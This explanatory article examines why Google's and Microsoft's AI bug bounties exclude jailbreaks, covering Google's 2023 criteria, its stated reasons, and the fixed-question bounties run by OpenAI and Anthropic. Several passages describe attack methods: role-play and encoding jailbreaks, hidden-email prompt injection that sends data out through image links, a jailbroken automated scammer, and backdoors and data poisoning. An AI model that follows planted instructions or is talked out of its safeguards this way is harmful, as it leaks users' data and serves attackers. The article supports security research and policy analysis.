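# Google and Microsoft AI Bug Bounties and Their Exclusion of Jailbreaks

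## How bug bounties work and how jailbreaks differ from prompt injection

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward program (VRP), is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report qualifying flaws in its products. Google has run one for its websites since November 2010. Microsoft runs several through the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives and judges vulnerability reports. In 2023 both companies extended the offer to AI products, but neither normally pays for jailbreaks, in which a user talks a chatbot into producing something it is meant to refuse. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a similar pattern across the industry, with many programs concentrating on traditional security vulnerabilities and leaving out bias, fairness and misinformation.

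### From report to reward

The process starts with a private report. Microsoft asks for the type of flaw, the product and version, step-by-step instructions for reproducing the problem on a fresh install, and an explanation of how an attacker could exploit it. Triage, the first assessment of the report, typically takes Microsoft up to two business days. A report that passes gets a case number and a case manager. Engineers then spend a few days to two weeks trying to reproduce the flaw and rating its severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Critical and Important flaws go to the product team for a fix. The case manager closes the others, and the researcher's portal then shows them as "Complete" even if no one has fixed them.

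A separate bounty team decides whether to pay. The report must be valid, and the researcher must be the first to submit it. Google calls this "First in, best dressed" in the early-2025 version of its general rules, and it pays only for flaws it did not already know about. Microsoft may pay the first outsider to report a flaw even if its own staff had already found it, as long as the fix has not been released.

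Bounty programs also expect researchers to follow coordinated disclosure, which means keeping a flaw private while the company repairs it and publishing afterwards. Microsoft requires confidentiality until the fix and requires detailed exploit code to stay private for another 30 days. A researcher who tries to set Microsoft a deadline forfeits the bounty. Google, which also finds flaws in other companies' software, gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, and accepts the same standard for itself.

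Bug bounties assume that a bug can be reproduced, distinguished from other bugs, and fixed. Someone at the company has to be able to repeat it from written instructions. The company also has to be able to tell who reported it first, so Microsoft treats two reports as duplicates if they need the same fix. Google pays 50% more for a report that includes a root-cause analysis and a proposed patch or mitigation, and the bargain over disclosure makes little sense unless a repair follows. An ordinary website flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, fits these assumptions well, but misbehavior by an AI model fits them less well.

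### The vocabulary of prompt attacks

Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the application's hidden instructions to the model. The user's message follows, along with any email, document or web page the user wants the assistant to handle. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence of text.

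NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by who the attacker is. It calls an attack by the system's primary user a direct prompting attack. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusal to give dangerous instructions. Direct prompt injection is one in which the user adds instructions to override more trusted ones, such as those in the system prompt. The terms overlap because a jailbreak is defined by its aim and direct prompt injection by its method. A user who gets a model to explain how to make a banned substance by telling it to disregard its system prompt has done both.

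Jailbreaking takes little equipment. Some techniques in NIST's catalog pit the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The user might tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes, or to play a character with no scruples. Others put the request into a form the model can understand but its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code, base64 (a standard way of encoding data as text) or a less common language. An attack called Crescendo spreads the request over several harmless-looking messages.

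In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants instructions in an email, document or web page, and the user's AI assistant follows them. Microsoft also calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. The purpose is often data exfiltration, which means moving the user's private data to someone not entitled to it.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* use the term "content issues" for harmful, false or policy-violating output, considered apart from any breach of an account or data. A jailbreak is one way to produce a content issue, but a model also produces one when it makes up a fact without any prodding.

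People use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, an article for Microsoft, treats "jailbreak" as another name for a direct prompt attack. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model itself. This confusion matters for a bounty program because a researcher who reports "a prompt injection" may have found a way into other people's mail or a way to make a chatbot swear.

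### The same instruction, typed and emailed

Suppose an employee, Ana, has an assistant that can search her mail and files. She tells it to ignore its earlier instructions, find the salary figures in her files and recite them as an obscene limerick. The assistant complies even though its system prompt forbids obscenity, but the limerick contains only figures that Ana could have opened herself.

Now an outsider sends Ana an email containing white text on a white background, which she doesn't see. The text tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, find the salary figures and put them into the address of an image. When Ana asks for a summary of her new mail, the application adds the email to her request, and the model treats the hidden text as an instruction. Microsoft (2025) describes how the theft then works: the assistant writes an image link that points to the attacker's server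 and has the stolen data encoded in it. Ana's browser automatically tries to load the image, and this request sends the figures to the server without Ana clicking on anything.

| | Ana types the instruction | An outsider emails it |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Ana, in her own chat | A sender with no access to the assistant |
| Who is harmed? | No other account holder; possibly the company's reputation | Ana and her employer |
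| Which boundary gives way? | The developer's rules on what the model may write | The barrier between Ana's account and everyone else |

Both companies pay for the emailed attack and not for the typed one.

Jailbreaks can hurt people other than the user. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes an operation by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. The team jailbroke a model into accepting the goal of scamming people, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The result was a proof of concept for an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. A criminal could run such a scam through their own access to the model, without first breaking into anyone's account.

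Whether the attacker typed the prompt or planted it does not fully determine whether an attack is a security problem. NIST points out that a user can attack a system directly to extract private information that the developer put in the model's context, or to make an AI agent run database commands that compromise the systems behind it. These attacks start in the attacker's own chat but target someone else's data or systems. Microsoft counts an indirect injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration or an action the user did not intend. Text in an email is supposed to influence a summary of that email, so influence alone does not qualify.

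Some examples fall in between. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve him for interview. No file leaves the recruiter's account, but the result is corrupted, and other applicants may lose an interview because of it.

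### What a company can fix

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both fit poorly with the assumptions behind a bug bounty. Reproducing them is the lesser difficulty. Model output is partly random, so a prompt that works in one chat may fail in the next, and an engineer may have to try it many times before concluding that the report is wrong.

Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same bug is harder. Suppose two researchers submit role-play jailbreaks with different characters and wording. If better safety training would fix both, the later report would be a duplicate by Microsoft's test, and so would many other jailbreaks. If the company instead blocks each prompt individually, every rewording would count as a new bug. David C warns against relying on such blocklists because attackers have endless ways to rephrase.

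His main argument about fixing prompt injection is that a complete fix may never exist. He compares it with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent that by using queries that keep the visitor's text separate from the commands, so the database never runs that text as a command. An LLM can't enforce such a separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider may always be able to manipulate into misusing them.

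If Google and Microsoft pay for reports of prompt injection even though nobody can fully fix it, then the lack of a complete fix cannot be the whole reason they refuse to pay for jailbreaks.

A company can stop the theft in the emailed attack without fixing the model, which sets it apart from a jailbreak. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw that let attackers steal data through image links, Microsoft blocked that route. It calls such a defense deterministic, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail however the model behaves. The assistant might still follow instructions in a stranger's email, but the salary figures would not leave by that route. Microsoft also relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it.

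A jailbreak usually offers no such later step to block, since any damage lies in the text itself. More safety training and better filters make jailbreaks less likely to succeed, but Microsoft would class such defenses as probabilistic. Jailbreaks are therefore a poor fit for a process that ends with a closed case, though reports of them can still be useful. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which considered AI bounties before either company had extended its own program to AI, acknowledged that the analogy with security bugs was imperfect. It suggested that a bounty might sometimes be worth paying even when no fix is available, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits.

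### Two ways of sorting the flaws

Google distinguished abuse risks from security vulnerabilities long before it had a chatbot. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines a vulnerability as a loophole that requires a fix, and an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when misused. Its example is a social network that lets people look up which of their contacts have joined. The feature works as designed, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use it to build a huge database of targets. Google would keep the feature and add the limit. Staff who triage a report decide whether it describes a vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue, and they pass abuse risks to specialists in Google's Trust & Safety team.

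A jailbreak looks more like an abuse risk than a vulnerability, since it exploits the same readiness to follow instructions that makes a model useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. In abuse reports, however, Google wants methods rather than single instances. For example, it is interested in a technique for flooding a Google Maps listing with undetected fake reviews, but not in a complaint about one business with suspicious ratings. Google (2018) had explained that valid abuse reports tend to lead to changes in a product's code, whereas ordinary complaints lead staff to remove single pieces of content.

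A reusable jailbreak does fairly well on that test because anyone can copy the method. But it fails Google's requirement for a clear victim or abuse scenario, because the company will most likely reject an attack that affects only the attacker's own experience. How much this requirement explains the exclusion of jailbreaks depends on whether one counts people outside the product as victims, such as the targets of the red team's talking scammer.

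Microsoft's red team instead classifies attacks by their impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide impacts into security (data exfiltration, data manipulation and credential theft) and safety (illegal and harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm). The same technique can lead to either. Prompts in languages that are rare in the training data are commonly used for jailbreaking, but in one operation the team used them to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to obtain private user data.

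The red team also records jailbreaks the same way it records data theft, by actor, weakness and impact. It found that a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content would often comply if the request appeared inside an image. It listed the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as generation of illegal content. Microsoft therefore regards jailbreaks as flaws and pays its own staff to look for them.

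When an outsider reports one of these flaws, do Google and Microsoft judge the report by which boundary the attacker crossed and who the victim was, or by something else? Do they apply the same test when the model's words themselves cause the harm?

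## Google's 2023 criteria for rewarding AI bugs

On 26 October 2023, Google (2023) published a table showing which AI flaws could earn outside researchers a reward. Jailbreaks were not eligible. A prompt injection generally qualified only if it changed a victim's account or led to a decision that affected the victim, but Google used other tests for leaked data and stolen models.

### Where the criteria came from

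The table partly resulted from a promise to the US government. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to voluntary commitments on AI, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). Under the fourth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies could either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who disclosed weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or add AI systems to their existing bug bounties.

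Google added AI to its existing bounty program, which already defined what counted as a bug. This made it easier to leave out jailbreaks, which a new bounty for unsafe behaviors would naturally have covered. The White House's voluntary commitments did not specify which flaws a company had to pay for. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on these commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and the team attributed much of this to the commitments' ambiguous wording. Companies averaged 34.4% on the commitment about outside reporting, and eight scored zero.

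Google had planned the expansion before promising it. When it released its Secure AI Framework, a set of security principles, in June 2023, Google listed extending its bug hunter programs to AI among the steps it was taking. *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, Google's statement on joining the commitments, described the expansion as already done. Researchers had no detailed list of what counted until Google published one in October.

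The categories in that list come from Google's AI red team. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) described six kinds of attack that they considered most realistic for real adversaries. Google combined two of them, backdoors and data poisoning, leaving five. Fabian and Crisp also noted that an attack can be fairly harmless against a model on its own but catastrophic once the model is built into a product with access to sensitive data. Many of the table's conditions follow this reasoning, because they depend on what the model's output can do.

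Google added the criteria to the rules of its Abuse VRP, which pays for reports of abuse risks. *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (Brown and Henson, 2018) had formally opened the company's rewards to techniques for bypassing its abuse, fraud and spam systems. *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020) reported that researchers had helped Google identify more than 750 previously unknown abuse risks. By 2023, Google had long paid for reports that were not strictly about security vulnerabilities, so it could not exclude jailbreaks on that ground alone.

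According to a later copy of the Abuse VRP rules, which still contains the AI table, rewards range from $100 to $13,337 depending on the impact and probability of the attack. A report that rates low on both earns only a credit in the hall of fame. *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) gave a higher maximum of $31,337, which was the figure for the wider reward program.

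### The five categories

| Category | In scope | Out of scope | What divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose output drives decisions directly affecting victims; extraction of a system prompt that contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in the user's own session | Effect on a victim, or sensitivity of the extracted prompt |
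| Training data extraction | Sensitive, non-public training data | Nonsensitive or public data | Sensitivity and secrecy of the data |
| Model manipulation | Backdoors and data poisoning, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without such a change | Change to a victim's account or data |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably fool a security control in a way an attacker can exploit | Wrong output with no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm | A realistic route to harm |
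| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or details of a non-confidential model | Exactness and confidentiality |

Google defined prompt attacks as adversarial prompts that influence a model in unintended ways. This definition covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection, so Google needed further conditions to separate them. One was a change of state, so hidden text that makes an assistant delete a victim's files would qualify. The other was a decision that directly affects a victim.

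Fabian and Crisp give an example that fits the decision condition. A webmail service uses an LLM to sort incoming mail into phishing and legitimate messages, and a phisher adds a paragraph in white text telling the LLM to classify his email as legitimate. The text doesn't change the victim's account, but it defeats a protection the victim relies on. In another of their examples, a student uses the same technique to fool an automatic grammar checker, adding an instruction to "just say the word 'correct'" to each sentence. Only the student gets a wrong answer, so Google would have had little reason to pay for the report. The job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV is a stronger candidate for a reward, at least if the recruiter uses a Google tool and acts on its answer.

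A researcher who got a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it follows, could earn a reward only if the prompt included sensitive information. Google did not define "sensitive" in the table, but a password would presumably qualify, while instructions to be polite and concise would not.

Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text that it memorized during training. An attacker can do this in their own chat without touching anyone's account, so instead of the account test, Google asked whether the text was sensitive and non-public. Fabian and Crisp imagine a case that would clearly count, in which an autocomplete feature has been trained on people's email. An attacker types the start of a sentence about why John Doe has been missing work, and the feature completes it by revealing that he was interviewing for another job.

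Another of their examples is less clear, because the table has no rule for data that is both sensitive and public. Researchers recovered several people's names, addresses and phone numbers from a language model, even though the details appeared only once in the training data. Fabian and Crisp present this as a risk for a model trained on the contents of the internet, but details copied from an open web page are arguably public, even if their reappearance is unwelcome.

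The model manipulation category covers attacks that change the model itself. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular word, that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. Data poisoning plants material in the training data to similar effect. Google would consider either only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. A backdoor also had to be in a model that Google owned and operated.

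This condition rules out one of the more worrying attacks that Fabian and Crisp describe. An attacker buys expired web domains that once hosted articles about a politician and rewrites the pages to be more positive. A model trained on those pages then produces favorable answers whenever the politician's name comes up. Fabian and Crisp cite research suggesting that control of 0.01% of the training data could be enough. Other people would unknowingly receive the slanted answers in their own sessions, but the attack would not alter anyone's account or stored data. The jailbreak exclusion therefore cannot be only about users who produce bad content in their own chats, since the model manipulation rows also exclude bad content that an attacker inflicts on strangers. A researcher could still have argued that the attack was a valid abuse issue under the table's general row, which covers flaws outside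 the five categories.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a model to badly misclassify it. Fabian and Crisp describe someone who adds noise to a photo of himself so that a website misidentifies him as a celebrity and adds the photo to its gallery. They also describe an attacker who uses a similar method to get forbidden photos past a social network's safety filter. Google would probably have treated the celebrity photo as a wrong answer without a serious path to harm. The forbidden photos would qualify if the filter counts as a security control, a term the table doesn't define. On that reading, Google would pay for getting harmful images past a guardrail but not for jailbreaking a chatbot, because other users would see the images.

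Google also offered rewards for attacks that steal its own confidential models by extracting their exact weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or exact architecture. Fabian and Crisp's report describes a slower kind of theft, in which a competitor sends a model many questions, records the answers and trains a new model on them. They expect such a copy to perform very similarly to the original if the competitor collects enough answers. Google would lose much of the commercial value of its model, but this attack is out of scope because the copy would not contain the original's weights.

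### What Google excluded, and why

The row on jailbreaks excludes "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", where "violative" means contrary to policy. Google put hallucinations, false statements a model makes up, in the same row. It explained that its generative AI products already had a dedicated channel for reporting such content, separate from the reward program.

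Having a separate channel for these reports is a weak reason for not paying for them, since Google also had a channel for security bugs and paid for reports sent there. A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave fuller reasons, including the difficulty of assessing a jailbreak's impact on users.

Google used red-teaming to look for these failures. Its progress report, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, describes an internal "Hack-AI-thon" in which hundreds of the company's security, safety and responsible AI experts held more than 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model. Google also took part in a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where over 2,000 people tested leading language models. It listed both events under its commitment to red-teaming and the bug bounty under its commitment on outside reporting.

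Google's publicity made the exclusion easy to miss. The table rules out hallucinations by name and does not mention bias. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023), which introduced the expanded program the same day, named unfair bias and hallucinations among the new concerns that generative AI raises. McKay, in *Google Boosts AI Security with Expanded Bug Bounties and Open-Source Protections*, told readers that Google would reward reports of both. Crouse correctly reported that hallucinations did not count.

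Google also excluded harm that people could already do with other tools. Its two examples were using an AI product to find a vulnerability in open-source software that existing analysis tools could find, and getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer is already online. This exclusion would rule out many jailbreaks even if Google had no rule about a user's own session. It would not cover a jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions unavailable anywhere else, but Google still would not pay for one, because the user obtained the instructions in their own session.

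The exclusion of issues that Google already knew about came from its wider reward program, but it is harder to apply to AI than to ordinary software. Google knew in 2023 that models could follow instructions hidden in a document, since its own red team had just published an example. If that general weakness had counted as a known issue, no prompt injection could have earned a reward. Google must therefore have meant something narrower, such as a particular route through a particular product, but it did not explain in the table how similar two attacks had to be to count as the same issue.

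Finally, Google excluded output that appears to reproduce copyrighted material, again because a reporting channel already existed. *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (Crisp and Keller, 2023) omitted this row when it restated the criteria that December, but the later copy of the Abuse VRP rules includes it.

### Five reports

Suppose that five researchers send reports to Google in November 2023.

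A user might ask Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, to play a retired car thief and get it to explain how to hot-wire a car. Google would decline a report of this under the row on content in the user's own session. The row on harm already possible with other tools would probably exclude it too, because the same instructions are easy to find online.

Another researcher sends a calendar invitation containing hidden text to a second account she owns, which stands in for the victim's. When she asks that account's assistant about the day ahead, it reads the invitation, follows the hidden text and deletes a meeting. The attack is in scope under the row on injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. If Google rated both the impact and the probability as medium, the later reward table would set the payment at $1,337.

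A third researcher has made a customer-service bot print its system prompt, which contains advice on tone and the password to an internal database. The password puts this in scope under the row on prompt extraction. If the prompt had contained only the advice on tone, the same row would exclude it, however clever the method.

A fourth has found a pattern of faint noise that reliably makes a photo app file pictures of mushrooms under "umbrellas". This is out of scope under the row on incorrect output with no compelling attack scenario. If the same kind of trick got malware past an email attachment scanner, it would be in scope under the row on security controls.

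The fifth report, on the theft of Ana's salary figures by email, is the borderline case. The theft is a standard example of a harmful prompt injection, but none of Google's rows on prompt attacks clearly describes it. Although Ana cannot see the instruction, the attacker only copies data, so her account and files are unchanged. The assistant also makes no decision about her. Google's rows on leaked information cover system prompts and training data, and the salary figures come from neither.

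The researcher could argue that Ana's files have changed state because they are no longer private. It would be more natural to cite the general row, which covers any bug that clearly meets Google's standards for a valid security or abuse issue. Stealing someone's private files should meet those standards, and the later Abuse VRP rules list privacy violations among the harms that determine an attack's impact. Google would probably accept the report, but under its general standards rather than any of its five AI categories.

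## Google's three reasons for not paying for jailbreaks

Google explained the exclusion of jailbreaks most fully in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, its review of the program's first year. The review is undated, but it must be from late 2024, because it refers to the October 2023 launch as "last year" and to Google's 2025 events as upcoming.

By then researchers had sent in more than 140 reports about Google's generative AI products, and Google had paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six had led a product team to make a change that removed or reduced the problem. In a March 2025 update, Google (2025) put the totals at over 150 reports and over $55,000. A live hacking event, which Google counted separately, brought in another 35 reports and paid out more than $87,000.

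Google paid a modest average of roughly $360 per report received, though it did not say how many reports earned anything. The one-in-six rate is more informative. It was similar to the rate across Google's whole reward program, so an in-scope report of an AI flaw was about as likely to lead to a fix as a report of an ordinary bug. The rate is little guide to how jailbreak reports would have fared, because Google had considered the difficulties of judging AI reports when it set the scope.

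Researchers consistently asked for a wider scope, and many were already finding jailbreaks that Google would not pay for. Google gave three reasons for having left them out:

- A jailbreak typically affects the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
- It is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are duplicates, and Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.
- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and it may be completely infeasible to stop them all.

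Google acknowledged that jailbreaks had real negative effects and said that it was constantly working on better defenses. Its reasons for not paying for them are about whether a bounty program can handle them.

### A prompt that works once in 100 tries

Google also said its staff sometimes cannot reproduce the flaw described in an AI report, even when the report is well written and includes a clear screen recording. This problem affects AI reports of every kind. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, can differ between products and change over time, so a flaw may disappear and later come back. Because the output is also partly random, staff who fail to reproduce a flaw can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the prompt only works about once in 100 tries.

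That last possibility is expensive to check. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This reaches 50% at 69 tries and 95% at 299. More reliable prompts need far fewer:

| Chance of success on each try | Tries for an even chance of seeing it | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
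| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

A triager who gave up on the 1% prompt after 100 failures would wrongly dismiss it 37% of the time. At a minute per try, 299 tries would take her about five hours. Software could repeat the prompt, but someone would still have to judge the answers or build a tool to judge them. Repetition also doesn't help if she is testing a different version of the model from the one the researcher used. Google said it would look for ways to collect the necessary technical details without compromising users' privacy. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, from October 2025, Google cited the same need for model and context details to justify sending content issues to in-product feedback.

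OpenAI handles the problem with a threshold. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, requires a prompt injection that hijacks a victim's AI agent to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A triager can check that in about five tries. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this threshold is far too high, because a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak.

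The objection is stronger for jailbreaks than for the injections to which OpenAI applies the threshold. A jailbreaker can keep trying in private, so at a 1% success rate he needs about 100 tries on average. Someone who emails a hidden instruction can't make the recipient ask for a summary 100 times, but he can email 10,000 people and expect about 100 successes if all their assistants read the message. So unreliable attacks of both kinds can do damage, and both are hard to reproduce. Since Google pays for injections anyway, poor reproducibility doesn't explain why it refuses to pay for jailbreaks.

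### Harm outside the session

Google's first reason applies to many jailbreaks. If a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, only that user sees the result. But the reason applies poorly when the user takes the output outside the session. The Microsoft red team's talking scammer would have called people who were not in the session and might never have used a Microsoft product. The same would be true of anyone injured by a weapon that a jailbroken model helped to build.

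Part of the difficulty comes from asking about the impact on users. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, likewise describes the successor program's security benefits as benefits to Google's users. Such a program should plainly protect Ana, whose assistant leaks her salary figures, but a stranger who gets a scam call is not a user in this sense, however badly he is hurt.

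Google's stated objection, though, was that the impact of jailbreaks is hard to assess, but its staff were already assessing other harms that are hard to measure. Google's abuse rules base rewards on a technique's probability and potential impact. To set a reward for a method of posting undetected fake reviews, someone has to guess how many people would use it and how many customers it would mislead. That is not obviously easier than guessing how many people would use a jailbreak to write scam scripts.

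Dangerous technical information is harder to assess. The model's answer does no damage until someone acts on it, and the same information may already be available in a library. Google would need a biologist as well as a security engineer to check whether instructions for growing a pathogen are accurate and new. That adds expense, but mainly for the jailbreaks most worth knowing about. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes that Google pay for jailbreaks that yield potentially dangerous information, which would let it keep rejecting merely obscene output without expert review.

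### Which jailbreaks are the same?

The second reason is stronger. Microsoft's test of whether two reports need the same fix doesn't help much with jailbreaks, because nobody knows in advance which prompts a round of safety training will block. Suppose one researcher uses the retired car thief to get hot-wiring instructions, another uses the same character to ask about picking a lock, and a third translates the first prompt into Zulu. Training might block the first and third prompts but leave the second working.

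If Google treats all three prompts as duplicates, two researchers get nothing, even though their prompts may need separate work. If it pays for all three, people can earn money by rewording their own or one another's jailbreaks.

Prompt injections are often easier to group than jailbreaks because the wording matters less. If hidden instructions in an email and a calendar invitation both send data out through the same image link, staff can treat the link as the flaw and pay whoever reported it first. With a jailbreak, they usually have only the prompt and the answer to compare.

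A large number of duplicate reports is not in itself a reason to exclude a type of flaw. Google reported in *Expanding Transparency*, a 2026 announcement about its main reward program, that it was receiving 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. The average report had also become three times as long, with researchers using AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Google kept the program open and decided to publish most reports that earn $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted in December 2026, so that researchers and their agents could learn from them. Engineers can usually tell whether two reports of an ordinary bug are duplicates by finding the faulty code.

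An open jailbreak bounty could attract more reports than Google can review, which is a better argument against it than the three reasons Google gave. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source program after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Jailbreaks take less skill to produce than software exploits, and an AI agent could generate and test variations all day. Many of the reports would be genuine, so Google couldn't dismiss them as quickly as invalid ones.

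### The supply of jailbreaks and the supply of injections

Google's third reason applies equally to prompt injections, which attackers can also reword endlessly. It can't explain why Google excludes jailbreaks unless jailbreak reports are less useful than injection reports.

The best reply is that an injection report can lead to a fix outside the model, such as blocking image links, as Microsoft did, or requiring an assistant to ask before it deletes a meeting. An application has a limited number of ways to send data out or change an account, and closing one of them stops every injection that relied on it, however it was worded.

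This justifies paying for the theft of Ana's salary figures or for the deleted meeting. It works less well for the phishing email that causes a mail filter to classify it as legitimate. The wrong decision is itself the harm, and it doesn't depend on a link or permission that the company could simply remove. The company could instead improve the model, add a second filter or stop using an LLM for that decision. Google's 2023 criteria nevertheless covered injections that influence decisions affecting a victim, so Google was prepared to pay for some attacks that had no simple fix.

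Jailbreaks can also reveal weaknesses outside the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. In Anthropic's tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When a jailbreak gets past such a filter, engineers can retrain the filter without altering the model. This fix is less dependable than disabling an image link, since some attacks will still get through. That is a good reason to pay less for jailbreaks, or to pay only for those that expose a broad weakness, but a weaker reason never to pay for them.

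### Bounties with a fixed set of questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for some jailbreaks. They avoid much of the trouble over duplicates by choosing the forbidden questions in advance and looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

In an early test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave 183 participants ten forbidden queries. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. In February 2025, Anthropic and the bug bounty company HackerOne began a larger challenge on a demonstration version of Claude. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one with a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks.

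The offers have since grown. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that extracts answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants and grades the answers for detail and accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions with a single prompt in a fresh chat, without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000.

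OpenAI's main prize for GPT-5.5 was easy to award because it went to the first person to clear all five questions. Nobody had to decide whether two people's prompts relied on the same trick, and even thousands of jailbreaks that each worked on only one question would not have qualified. Anthropic still has to judge whether a universal jailbreak is novel, but it has far fewer candidates to compare than if it accepted every jailbreak.

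Fixed questions also ease Google's other difficulties. The company decides which harm matters when it writes the questions, so its staff don't have to assess the impact of each new subject. They can also rerun a submitted prompt on a known model with the same questions. An unlimited supply of jailbreaks is less of a financial problem when only the first success wins the main prize. Staff still need some judgment, as HackerOne's "borderline" category suggests.

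Both programs cover a narrow kind of harm, admit people by application and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they don't show that Google should accept every jailbreak. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes much the same sort of jailbreak that Google rejects, such as one that produces rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. But Google's three reasons are objections to an open-ended bounty, and they don't rule out a private contest with a fixed target.

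### The grants Google promised

In its first-year review, Google said it planned instead to give grants to specific researchers to study types of AI flaws that were out of scope, including jailbreaks. It hoped to learn how to assess jailbreaks objectively, classify their impact and recognize duplicates. Success would have weakened Google's first two reasons for excluding them.

A grant suits jailbreaks better than a bounty in some ways. The abuse grants that Google described in 2021 paid invited researchers before they started work, and the researchers could still earn ordinary rewards for in-scope flaws. Because a grant pays for the research itself, it doesn't matter who finds a jailbreak first, and the company pays the same amount even if the researcher finds 50.

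It is unclear whether Google ever awarded these grants. Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* list four types of grant, for newly launched products, sensitive products, recent security fixes and the abuse of product features. None is specifically for AI or jailbreaks. The *VRP 2025 Year in Review* does not mention jailbreak grants either, although it covers the new AI reward program and an AI hacking event in Tokyo that paid more than $400,000.

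Google could have awarded grants for studying product abuse without announcing it, since it tells researchers which products are eligible only after awarding the grant. These grants are worth $500 to $3,133.70 and cover problems outside traditional security. It is harder to tell what Google would have learned from them, because the standard rules don't require recipients to find anything, and the survey about their research is optional.

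## Google's dedicated AI reward program of 2025

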